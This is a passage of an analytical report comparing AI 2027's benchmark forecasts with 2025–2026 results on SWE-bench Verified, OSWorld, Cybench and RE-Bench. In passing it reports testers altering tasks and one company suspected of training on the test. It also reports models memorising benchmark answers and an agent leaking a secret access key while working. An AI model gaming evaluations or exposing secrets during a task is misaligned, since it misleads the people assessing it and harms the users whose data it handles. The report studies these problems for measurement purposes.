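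OpenAI might have reached 85% earlier without disclosing it, because it had stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores. Its strongest candidate was GPT-5.4, released on 5 March 2026, which scored 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro, between Opus 4.6 at 53.4% and Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. If scores on the two tests rise together, GPT-5.4 would have scored 83% or 84% on SWE-bench Verified. This estimate is crude because the companies use different scaffolds, but it gives no reason to choose an earlier date for the 85% mark.

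In Epoch AI's independent tests, no listed model has reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The highest score is 83%, by Opus 4.7. Epoch measured Opus 4.6 at 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76%. These three scores are two to five points below the ones the companies reported. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up how the developers fixed the bug.

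Those precautions may explain part of the gap, and so may the effort companies put into prompts and settings for their own models. No model on Epoch's list has reached 85%. But AI 2027 did not specify independent testing, and the scores people quoted when it appeared were mostly the companies' own. Judging the forecast only by Epoch's results would hold it to a stricter kind of score than the one it started from, which would repeat the mistake of comparing single attempts with parallel ones.

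## Computer use: when agents reached 65% on OSWorld

Agents came closer to the forecast on computer use than on coding, at least on the version of OSWorld that testers now use. The best published score on that version by 31 August 2025 was 60.8%, 4.2 points below the 65% in *AI 2027*'s footnote. A system that made ten attempts at each task passed 65% on 3 October, and a model that made one attempt at each passed it on 24 November. But the footnote cited the original version of OSWorld, where the best scores were lower and no known result reached 65%.

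### What changed in the test

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, replaced the test with a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, on 28 July 2025, about five weeks before the deadline. According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months working through about 300 problems reported by AI companies and other users.

Many of the problems came from live websites. Some sites had started to block automated visitors, and speedtest.net had dropped an export feature that one task depended on. Other problems came from checking scripts that accepted only one of several right answers. One task required the agent to join two data files but didn't specify how to handle their header rows, and the repaired script gives full marks for any valid way of joining them. In some tasks, the testing software began its setup before a program had finished loading,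 so the agent started from the wrong place.

Most of these repairs should make the test easier, because agents no longer lose points for correct work. A few could make it harder, because XLANG Lab tightened some instructions. For example, requiring an agent to use only the built-in features of the image editor GIMP rules out some workarounds.

XLANG Lab wanted old and new scores to stay comparable, so it mainly changed the checking scripts and reworded tasks only when it had to. Epoch AI described a bigger change, finding that the July update affected most of the task instructions and that the lab had since changed about another 10%. These accounts could both be true if many of the edits were small. A score from 2026 still comes from a slightly different test than a score from August 2025. Many people also still call the repaired version "OSWorld", which adds to the confusion.

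### Whether the two versions count as one test

The table shows three of the systems that have scores on both versions.

| System | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 35.8% |
| Operator | 38% | 31.3% |
| GTA1 with GPT-5 | 55.6% | 63.4% |

Aaron Staley and the post's author debated the first two rows in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, which had at first compared the forecast with scores on the repaired test without mentioning the change. Staley objected that the original and repaired tests were different benchmarks and pointed to the eight-point rise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The author replied that Operator's score had fallen by seven points, so the new test was not clearly easier, and that skilled people scored around 70% on both. Staley then withdrew his claim that progress was obviously slower than forecast, but wondered whether anyone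 had retested people on the new version.

Apparently no one has retested people on the repaired tasks. XLANG Lab takes its human score of about 72% from the original 2024 study. If the repairs made the tasks fairer, people would probably score higher on them too, so the human score doesn't show that the original and repaired versions are equally hard.

The drop in Operator's score is also weak evidence. OpenAI's 38% came from runs of up to 200 steps, while XLANG Lab allowed 50 or 100. The step limit probably matters little here, since Operator's model scored no higher with 100 steps (30.5%) than with 50 (31.3%). The change of tester may matter more. XLANG Lab ran the model in a scaffold it had built from public examples, while OpenAI had presumably tuned its own. The lab also complained, without naming anyone, that some testers had kept private copies of the old test and altered tasks to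 get higher scores.

The same doubt applies to the rise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the third pair of scores also shows a rise. GTA1, a research system from Salesforce and two universities, scored 55.6% on the original test and 63.4% on the repaired one. Staley gave the 55.6% as the likely best score on the original test in October 2025.

Two of the three systems in the table gained about eight points. If that is typical of strong agents, a score of 60.8% on the repaired test would correspond to about 53% on the original. This conversion is rough because it is based on very few systems, and Operator's scores don't fit it.

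XLANG Lab calls OSWorld-Verified an "in-place upgrade" but asks users to compare new results only with other results from the repaired version. That is good advice for ranking agents, but it means the forecast can't be tested perfectly, because nearly everyone stopped publishing scores on the original version, which the footnote cited.

The forecast missed clearly on the original version. The best score that wingspan found in mid-July was 45.2%, almost 20 points short, and if Staley's figure for October is right, the gap was still at least nine points at the end of August. The forecast missed by only 4.2 points on the repaired version. This second comparison uses far more results, and the repaired test better measures the ability that *AI 2027* was forecasting.

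### The best score at the deadline

The 60.8% score came from CoAct-1, a research system from Salesforce, the University of Southern California and the University of Washington. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai et al., 2025) mostly calls the test OSWorld, but the caption of its results table identifies it as the verified version, and XLANG Lab also lists the score under that version. The rise from 45.2% in mid-July to 60.8% on 4 August therefore reflects a change of test as well as better agents.

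CoAct-1 splits the work among several OpenAI models. One of them, o3, breaks a task into parts and assigns each one either to o4-mini, which writes and runs scripts, or to the model behind Operator, which clicks and types. When either finishes, o3 gets a short summary and a new screenshot, then chooses the next step.

CoAct-1 scored much higher than o3 or Operator's model alone, which reached 23.0% and 31.4% with 100 steps. Song and colleagues found that it scored 50.7% without its programmer and 35.7% without its clicking model. The full system completed tasks in about ten steps on average, but it needed a higher limit for the difficult ones. It scored 39.8% when limited to 15 steps and 60.8% when limited to 150.

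CoAct-1 used no models released after April 2025, so the best score at the deadline came more from scaffolding than from any model released over the summer.

A gap of 4.2 points is about 15 of the 361 tasks. It is probably not due to chance, because when the company Simular ran a similar system ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

Single models scored well below the target. The best score XLANG Lab lists by the deadline for a model running in a simple loop, without a team of helpers, was 47.3%. It belongs to AutoGLM-OS-9B, a small specialised model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI that could also run code and read a text listing of the screen. Claude Sonnet 4 led the general-purpose models with 43.9%, which is 21 points below the forecast and may be closer to what customers had. OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent in July, but wingspan noticed that the announcement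 gave no OSWorld score.

Research systems belong in the count because the footnote doesn't exclude them and anyone could download CoAct-1's code. Without them, the forecast would have missed by more. A computer-using agent on sale in August 2025 would probably have been much less capable than the system that scored 60.8%.

### When agents passed 65%

Most of the dates and scores in the next table come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's official results kept by a company that makes computer-using agents. The rows for the 45.2% score, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSAgent, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from other sources. Scores that companies reported for bare models count as single attempts because nothing suggests otherwise. All the scores except the first are for OSWorld-Verified.

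| Date | System | Score | Attempts per task | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2025 | Best system on the original OSWorld | 45.2% | Not stated | Not stated |
| 28 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | One | Bare model |
| 28 July 2025 | GTA1 with o3 | 53.1% | One | Research scaffold |
| 31 July 2025 | Agent S2.5 with o3 | 56.0% | One | Research scaffold |
| 4 August 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% | One | Research scaffold |
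| 18 August 2025 | AutoGLM-OS-9B | 47.3% | One | Bare model |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | One | Bare model |
| 3 October 2025 | GTA1 with GPT-5 | 63.4% | One | Research scaffold |
| 3 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | Ten | Research scaffold |
| 23 October 2025 | OSAgent (disputed) | 76.3% | Not stated | Not stated |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | One | Bare model |
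| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | One | Research scaffold |
| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | Ten | Research scaffold |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | One | Bare model |
| 17 April 2026 | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | One | Scaffold |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | One | Bare model |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | One | Scaffold |
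| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | One | Bare model |

Bare models improved quickly just after the deadline. Anthropic reported a score of 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the official record later listed it at 62.9%, 19 points above Claude Sonnet 4, which had come out four months earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, the newer model scored only 4.5 points higher than the older one.

Simular's Agent S3, running on GPT-5, was the first system past 65%. It reached 69.9% with ten attempts at each task and a method for picking the best one. With one attempt, it averaged 62.6%. *Checking in on AI-2027* dates the 69.9% result to 3 October, and the official record dates it to 4 October.

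Single-attempt and multiple-attempt systems are harder to tell apart here than in coding. The official record lists GTA1 as single-attempt because it goes through each task once. But Song and colleagues explain that at each step it proposes several possible actions and has another model choose among them. GTA1 with GPT-5 scored below 65%, so its classification doesn't affect the dates when agents reached that score.

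The most doubtful result came later that month. AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) claims 76.26% for the company's OSAgent as of 23 October, far above every other system at the time. Observers suspected that the company had trained its agent on the test's tasks. The score appeared on the official leaderboard for a while and then disappeared, although the company stood by it. It is safer to leave this result out unless there is a better explanation of how a new company beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models by so much.

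Claude Opus 4.5 was then the first to pass 65% with a single attempt, scoring 66.3% according to Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*. Anthropic released the model on 24 November, and the score was public by the end of the year, since Epoch AI at first recorded it as the best result of 2025.

The single-attempt date moves to 11 December if only results in the official record count. For those results, XLANG Lab either runs the agents itself or accepts run logs from institutions it trusts. If the agent must also be a bare model, the date moves to March 2026.

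| Counting rule | First score of 65% or more | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original OSWorld | None known | – |
| OSWorld-Verified, several attempts allowed | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% | 3 October 2025 |
| OSWorld-Verified, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.5, 66.3% | 24 November 2025 |
| One attempt, official record only | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5, 66.0% | 11 December 2025 |
| One attempt, official record, bare model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% | 8 March 2026 |

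Under the rule closest to the single-attempt rule used for coding, agents reached 65% on OSWorld on 24 November. Accepting several attempts makes the date seven weeks earlier. It makes no difference in coding, where no published parallel-attempt score passed 85% sooner than a single-attempt score did.

Respondents to the survey about AI in 2025 expected slower progress on this test than *AI 2027* did. They predicted that the best score would rise from 24.5% to 60% by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI. CoAct-1 reached 60% in early August. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about computer use and the survey was too cautious, but both were too optimistic about coding.

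### From 65% to 80%

Epoch AI later corrected its best score for 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6%, which was achieved by a new version of Agent S3 that combined Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Simular (2025) announced that the agent had beaten the human score of 72.36%. The lead is less than one task out of 361, and Agent S3 had ten attempts at each task.

GPT-5.4 passed the same mark by a wider margin in March 2026. Blockchain.News' *OSWorld AI News List* (2026) reported on 5 March that the model scored 75% and described it as the first general-purpose model to outperform people on the test.

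The first score above 80%, the level *AI 2027* had forecast for early 2026, appears in the official record on 20 April 2026. Holo3-35B-A3B, a model that H Company built for computer use, averaged 80.4% over two runs. The runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so one of them must have scored below 80%.

A clearer result followed on 21 May, when the company Pointer reached 83.6% with a scaffold around Claude Opus 4.7. The same scaffold scored 81.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than nine points above that model's official score on its own.

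Among the largest AI companies, OpenAI came close to 80% with GPT-5.5, which scored 78.7% according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June. By the start of August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% in the official record, and a scaffold from the company Intelligence Indeed led with 90.2%.

### Longer tasks

These scores are weak evidence of how well agents handle long tasks, because the median OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes a much harder successor with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them, compared with over 80% of the tasks in the original OSWorld.

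One of the new tasks is an expense claim. The agent has to read a guide to the company's reimbursement rules, find the receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and fill in a form on an old-fashioned web portal. It also needs employee details that appear only in an earlier report. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what it should claim. If the records contradict each other, it should ask the user, played by another AI model, before submitting anything.

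A script checks an average of 27 points in each task, and a task counts as completed only if all of them are right. The partial score, which gives credit for each correct point, is much higher. Claude Opus 4.8 got 54.8%, so on average it did about half of what a task required.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than about two and three-quarter hours.

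The agents could usually operate the programs. They failed because they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Some also did damage. One uploaded a software project as asked but exposed a secret access key stored in one of the project's files.

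Cost is another obstacle. *OSWorld 2.0* puts the best agent's cost at about $72 per task attempted, which works out to roughly $350 per task completed.

Snorkel AI, a company that produces training data, lists the newer Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, more than double the best score in the paper. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives that percentage, so the run probably left some tasks out.

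Steel.dev, another site that collects scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7%, but Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. The model's partial score was 77.9%, the highest in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which covers results up to early September.

Companies often advertise the partial score, which is easy to mistake for the share of tasks completed. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Steel.dev, the 72.6% is a partial score on a selection of tasks that run without internet access. Agent S3 also scored 72.6% in December 2025, but on OSWorld-Verified, where the score was the share of two-minute tasks it completed.

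## The scenario's benchmark targets for early 2026

In a footnote to its chapter on early 2026, *AI 2027* makes three more benchmark forecasts for Agent-1, the model that the fictional OpenBrain releases in that period. The targets are 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench (which tests hacking skills), and 1.3 on RE-Bench (which tests machine-learning engineering). The footnote has no target for SWE-bench Verified, where the mid-2025 forecast was furthest off.

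Lifland took mid-2025 to mean 31 August 2025. On the same reading, early 2026 means 30 April 2026, almost 13 months after the scenario came out.

*AI 2027* compares each target to human performance, but its comparison for OSWorld contradicts the earlier footnote. It describes the early 2026 target of 80% as "equivalent to a skilled but non-expert human", while the footnote on the mid-2025 forecast put a typical person of that kind at 70%. The students who took the original test scored about 72%, which supports the lower number. *AI 2027* doesn't explain the change, which may be a mistake.

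Because of this contradiction, the result depends on whether you score the description or the number. Agents had clearly passed the students' score by early March 2026, several weeks before they reached 80%. The verdict below uses 80%, the harder standard.

### OSWorld: met, just

Agents passed the 80% target on OSWorld-Verified on 20 April 2026, ten days before the deadline, but the margin was so small that it could have been due to chance. The first score clearly above the target came on 21 May, three weeks after the deadline.

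Most of the progress came near the end. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites OpenAI's own results, in which GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%. If "early 2026" meant the middle of that period, around the end of February, the forecast would have missed by several points, because the best agents still scored in the low 70s.

All these scores, like those for the 65% target, are from the repaired test. Nobody seems to have published a score near 80% on the original.

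### Cybench: met early

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four "capture the flag" contests, in which teams of security specialists compete to break into systems built for the purpose. Each challenge hides a secret piece of text, the flag, which contestants submit to prove they have succeeded. In one challenge, contestants might be given an encrypted message and the program that encrypted it, and have to find a flaw that lets them read the message without the key. Others involve attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

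An AI agent gets a terminal and the usual hacking tools. The scores come from the "unguided" version of the test, according to Epoch AI, in which the agent must complete the whole challenge without a list of intermediate steps. The challenges vary in difficulty, and the hardest took expert teams nearly 25 hours, according to AI World. *AI 2027* described its target of 85%, or 34 of the 40 challenges, as matching a top professional team on tasks that take such teams four hours.

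The best score rose from 35% at the end of 2024 to 82% at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the 82% in November, when Anthropic tested it on 39 of the 40 challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, had scored 60%.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed the target on 5 February 2026, 12 weeks before the deadline, with a single-attempt score of 93%. Anthropic averaged this score over 30 tries at each challenge. Opus 4.6 solved every challenge at least once, and Anthropic declared the test saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart.

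Anthropic left three challenges out of Opus 4.6's test because of technical problems and lack of time, but the omissions don't affect whether the models reached the target. If Opus 4.6 had failed all three every time, it would still have scored 86% on the full test. Opus 4.5 would have stayed below 83% even if it had always solved the one challenge missing from its test.

Another company may have met the target slightly sooner by publishing a score above 85% between New Year and 5 February. The date also depends on which challenges are counted. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported results on only 35 of the 40 challenges. On that smaller set, Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had already met the target with 89%, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both scored 100%.

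The comparison with professional teams is harder to confirm than the score. Contest teams race each other on problems they have never seen, while the Cybench challenges are public. Opus 4.6 also did less well on Anthropic's wider set of hacking challenges. Even with 30 tries at each, it failed two of 18 in cryptography and two of seven that involved taking control of a remote server. It also failed many of the hardest tasks in Anthropic's other security tests. The 85% forecast was still too cautious by nearly three months.

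### What a score on RE-Bench means

METR's RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Bench, has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip or fine-tuning the old language model GPT-2. The agent receives working code and has to improve the code's result as much as it can.

The results come in different units, such as seconds for one problem and prediction error for another, so METR converts each to a scale on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1. The final score is the average across the problems.

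In one problem, the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The starting script takes 300 seconds and scores 0. The expert's version takes 94 seconds and scores 1, and anything faster scores more than 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from February 2026, cut the time to 47 seconds, half the expert's.

A score of 1.3 therefore means that an agent's average improvement over the starting code was 30% larger than that of the experts' reference solutions, measured on METR's scale. *AI 2027* equates this score with "top expert humans given 8 hours", which implies that people can beat the reference solutions. Epoch AI put the maximum average score higher still, at about 1.82, using estimates of the best possible result on each problem.

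An agent could reach an average score of 1.3 by doing extremely well on two problems and worse than the expert on the rest, because the estimated maximum is about 2.5 on some problems and only 1.25 on another.

The problems are also much tidier than real research. The agent has a clear goal and can usually measure its own progress, while a researcher at an AI company works on a codebase of millions of lines and often has to decide what to try. *AI 2027* allows for this by calling the benchmark tasks "well-defined". A high score would not show that AI could do an engineer's job. When Anthropic studied how its staff used Opus 4.6, it found that the model failed many real research tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

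### RE-Bench: the target can't be resolved

The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.61. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro's 1.13. The highest score published before the deadline at the end of April 2026 was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27, which Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* on 19 February.

At face value, 1.27 misses the forecast by 0.03, but the score is too imprecise to settle the forecast because Google runs only five of the test's seven problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company leaves out the other two because they require internet access. One is fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions, and the other is building a scaffold that helps a model solve programming-contest problems in Rust.

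The Gemini 3.1 Pro card cites that report for its methods, so its average of 1.27 presumably also covers only five of the seven problems. To average 1.3 across all seven, the model would have needed about 1.38 on the two it didn't attempt. It is unclear whether it could have scored that high.

The time allowed is another complication. Google generally counts the agent's best result from 16 two-hour attempts at each problem, or 32 hours in total. To estimate this, it runs each problem 24 times, repeatedly draws 16 of those runs at random and takes the top score from each draw. In one problem, the agent can't see its own score and so couldn't know which attempt to submit, so Google uses the average instead.

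This score comes from parallel attempts, and the agent had four times as long as the experts in *AI 2027*'s comparison. The scenario doesn't specify a time limit for the AI, so Google's method is a legitimate but generous test of the forecast. A single eight-hour run might well have scored lower.

Even the score for Gemini 3 Pro is uncertain. Epoch AI gives 1.13, but Google DeepMind gave 1.04 for the same model in February, when it compared the two generations. The 1.13 may be an estimate from a chart. The difference of 0.09 is three times the gap between 1.27 and the target.

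No one appears to have published a higher score by 30 April. Google had few chances to, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no new Pro or full-size Flash model between 19 February and 19 May. Epoch AI had already noted that the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models of late 2025 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had tested them. Google also seems to be moving away from RE-Bench. In August, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gave no RE-Bench score in its assessment of machine-learning research, only a judgement that the model can complete single coding tasks but can't link them into a whole research project.

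Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on its own set of research tasks, some of which resemble RE-Bench problems. In one, the model has to speed up the training of a language model. Anthropic considers a fourfold speedup equal to four to eight hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold one. On a longer task, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the complex tests. The pass mark was 90%, which Anthropic estimated would take a person 40 hours to reach.

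Some model could probably have scored 1.3 on RE-Bench by the end of April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in February, and Mythos Preview, released in April, was much better at programming than earlier models. But nobody ran the test that would confirm this, so the forecast is best considered unresolved. The highest published score was slightly below the target.

Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, were no more cautious about RE-Bench than about the other tests. Both took part in the survey about AI in 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did worst on the RE-Bench question compared with other forecasters, because they expected faster progress.

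### Compared with the mid-2025 targets

Models met the early-2026 targets much closer to schedule than the mid-2025 targets. For SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Cybench, the table uses the dates when models met the targets in a single attempt. The OSWorld date is for the repaired version of the benchmark.

| Target | Deadline | First reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 85% | 31 August 2025 | 16 April 2026 | 7.5 months late |
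| OSWorld, 65% | 31 August 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 12 weeks late |
| Cybench, 85% | 30 April 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 weeks early |
| OSWorld, 80% | 30 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 10 days early |
| RE-Bench, 1.3 | 30 April 2026 | No known result | Unresolved; best score 1.27 |

By the end of April 2026, models had reached four of the scenario's five benchmark targets, including the coding target they had missed by a wide margin in August 2025. Judged only by the scores at that date, the forecasts would look close to right.

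Part of the improvement comes from the choice of tests. Cybench scores rose unusually fast in 2025, and SWE-bench Verified, the test with the longest delay, has no early-2026 target. The AI Futures Project has graded only the predictions for 2025, so it has not assessed the early-2026 numbers.

OSWorld is the only test with a target in both periods, so it gives the most direct comparison. *AI 2027* forecast a rise of 27 points in the five months to the end of August 2025, then only 15 points in the next eight months. Agents reached 65% twelve weeks late, but they then climbed to 80% in less than five months, which made up the whole delay.

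## Whether faults in the tests explain the misses

Both tests contain tasks whose checks reject correct work. With enough such tasks, agents could have had the abilities *AI 2027* forecast and still scored below its targets. This explanation looks most plausible for SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI abandoned its own test in February 2026, partly over faulty problems.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

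OpenAI examined the 138 of the 500 problems (27.6%) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 separate runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a detail of the developers' solution that a correct repair doesn't need. One of these problems comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. A user wanted its diagram tool to show the data types that programmers note in their code. The developers' repair added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, which doesn't appear in the bug report. An agent that fixes the diagrams but gives its helper a different name fails with an import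 error.

In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked behavior the description leaves out. For example, a single pull request to the algebra library sympy fixed three bugs in a function called `nthroot_mod`. The problem description covers only one, where the function missed zero as a solution to certain equations. The tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

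### The highest attainable score

The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the test. If no agent could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, or 418 problems, seven fewer than the 425 needed to reach the coding target of 85%.

Even so, a ceiling of 83.6% would explain little of the miss, because it is only 1.4 points below the target. The best score at the deadline, 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, was 9.1 points below the ceiling, so the model was still failing at least 45 problems in which OpenAI had found no fault.

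There is also good evidence that the ceiling was higher. In June 2025, Brand and Denain made a lower estimate of the share of faulty problems, 5% to 10%. They checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five systems on the public leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole test. Applying it also to problems that only one or two of the five systems had solved gave 10%. Their estimate was lower even though they judged the problems strictly. For example, they counted a problem as invalid because its description mentioned negative hours and its tests also checked negative minutes.

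Epoch AI later found that, across its own runs, models had solved 87% of the problems at least once. It doubted that flawed problems had kept scores near 80% and found it slightly puzzling that scores hadn't come closer to 90%. The 87% combines the successes of many models, so no one model could have scored that high. In Epoch's tests, no single model has scored above 83%, which is about what a ceiling near 84% would produce.

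The companies' later results rule out a hard ceiling at that level. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, or about 438 problems, so it must have passed at least 20 of the 82 that OpenAI called faulty. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of them.

An agent can pass a faulty problem by guessing the function name that the tests expect, especially if the project names similar functions predictably, or by fixing nearby bugs it wasn't asked to fix. OpenAI described the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", which allows for an occasional success.

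An agent may also remember the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from Django's later history and guessed that the developers had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the release notes list it under version 4.1.

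A faulty problem can lower a score even if it is still possible to solve. The next table estimates how Opus 4.1 might have done on a repaired test. The last column assumes that the model failed every faulty problem and would have solved the repaired versions as often as it solved the other problems.

| Estimate of faulty problems | Number out of 500 | Ceiling if none can be passed | Opus 4.1 on a repaired test |
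|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, low | 25 | 95% | 78% |
| Brand and Denain, high | 50 | 90% | 83% |
| OpenAI | 82 | 83.6% | 89% |

By OpenAI's count of faulty problems, repairs could have lifted Opus 4.1 past the target. But the assumption behind this is generous, because Opus 4.1 probably already passed some of the faulty problems, and problems chosen because o3 struggled with them would probably remain harder than average after repair.

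The faults also don't explain why progress slowed in the summer of 2025, since the faulty problems were in the test before, during and after the slowdown. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible, the best Claude model's failures on the other 418 fell by about half between February and May, by only a sixth between May and August, and by 70% between August and November.

### Memorised answers

Contamination, the presence of a test's problems or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because all its problems and solutions are public, and half the problems date from 2020 or earlier. A model trained on a fix may reproduce it without working out what was wrong.

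OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each problem's description, the developers' fix and the tests, and could spend up to 15 turns trying different prompts to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each response contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples they published.

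Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, described the bug, in which Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and reproduced the corrected pattern and its line numbers. GPT-5.2 reproduced another Django repair from a fragment of the bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 recited several lines of code and the comment above them. This is weaker evidence that it had memorised a repair, because those lines were in the public code before the repair and the developers fixed the bug by deleting them.

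OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It didn't report how many problems were affected or how many points memorization added to the scores. The three models also came out after August 2025, so OpenAI's finding doesn't show how contaminated the models behind the missed forecast were.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, one of two studies that tested older models, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name, but no access to the code, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, o3, named a correct file for 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while no model got above 53% on problems from other popular Python projects. A gap remained when the researchers excluded reports that mentioned a file path.

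Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that each repair had changed and asked models to write them again. For Claude Opus 4, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in its answers matched the developers' code. On newer problems from the same projects, the highest figure for any model was 18.2%. Knowing Django well should help about equally with old and new Django bugs, so this difference is good evidence that the model remembered particular repairs.

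Their most striking result is less convincing. Given only the lines just before a bug, Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 31.6% of the problems, up from 12.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many repairs in the test are only a few lines long, so a good programmer might write some of them identically by chance. The researchers ran this experiment only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison to show how often that happens.

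Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to name every file that a repair had changed, given only the bug report. Claude 3.7 did this for 63% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12% in BeetleBox, a collection from other well-known projects. When one correct file was enough, the figures were 71% and 45%. Part of the larger gap may therefore exist because repairs in BeetleBox involve more files.

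These experiments show that models remember parts of the test, but not how much their scores depend on that memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closer to measuring this by disguising the projects. They renamed files, functions and classes consistently, so that a name like `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each bug without changing how the code behaved. Agents worked on the disguised code, and the researchers translated the agents' patches back to run the usual tests.

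All four models solved fewer disguised problems. DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 72.8% to 66.8% and GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the most, by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of contamination. Renaming hurt performance more than any other change. In one Django problem, an agent took 37 steps with the original code and 217 with the disguised version, and produced the same patch both times.

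To check whether the disguise itself made the problems harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 problems created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 problems (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, but 19 is too few to rule out a modest effect. The disguise also keeps models from using ordinary knowledge of Django, which a human developer would be expected to have, so the drops probably overstate how much models gain from memorised answers.

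DeepSeek-v4-Flash, whose original score was the closest to Opus 4.1's, lost six points on unfamiliar code. If Opus 4.1 had lost as much, it would have scored about 68.5%, and its gap to the forecast 85% would have grown from 10.5 points to 16.5. Contamination probably raised the starting scores behind the forecast too, so this adjustment lowers the estimate of ability much more than the estimate of the gain since April 2025.

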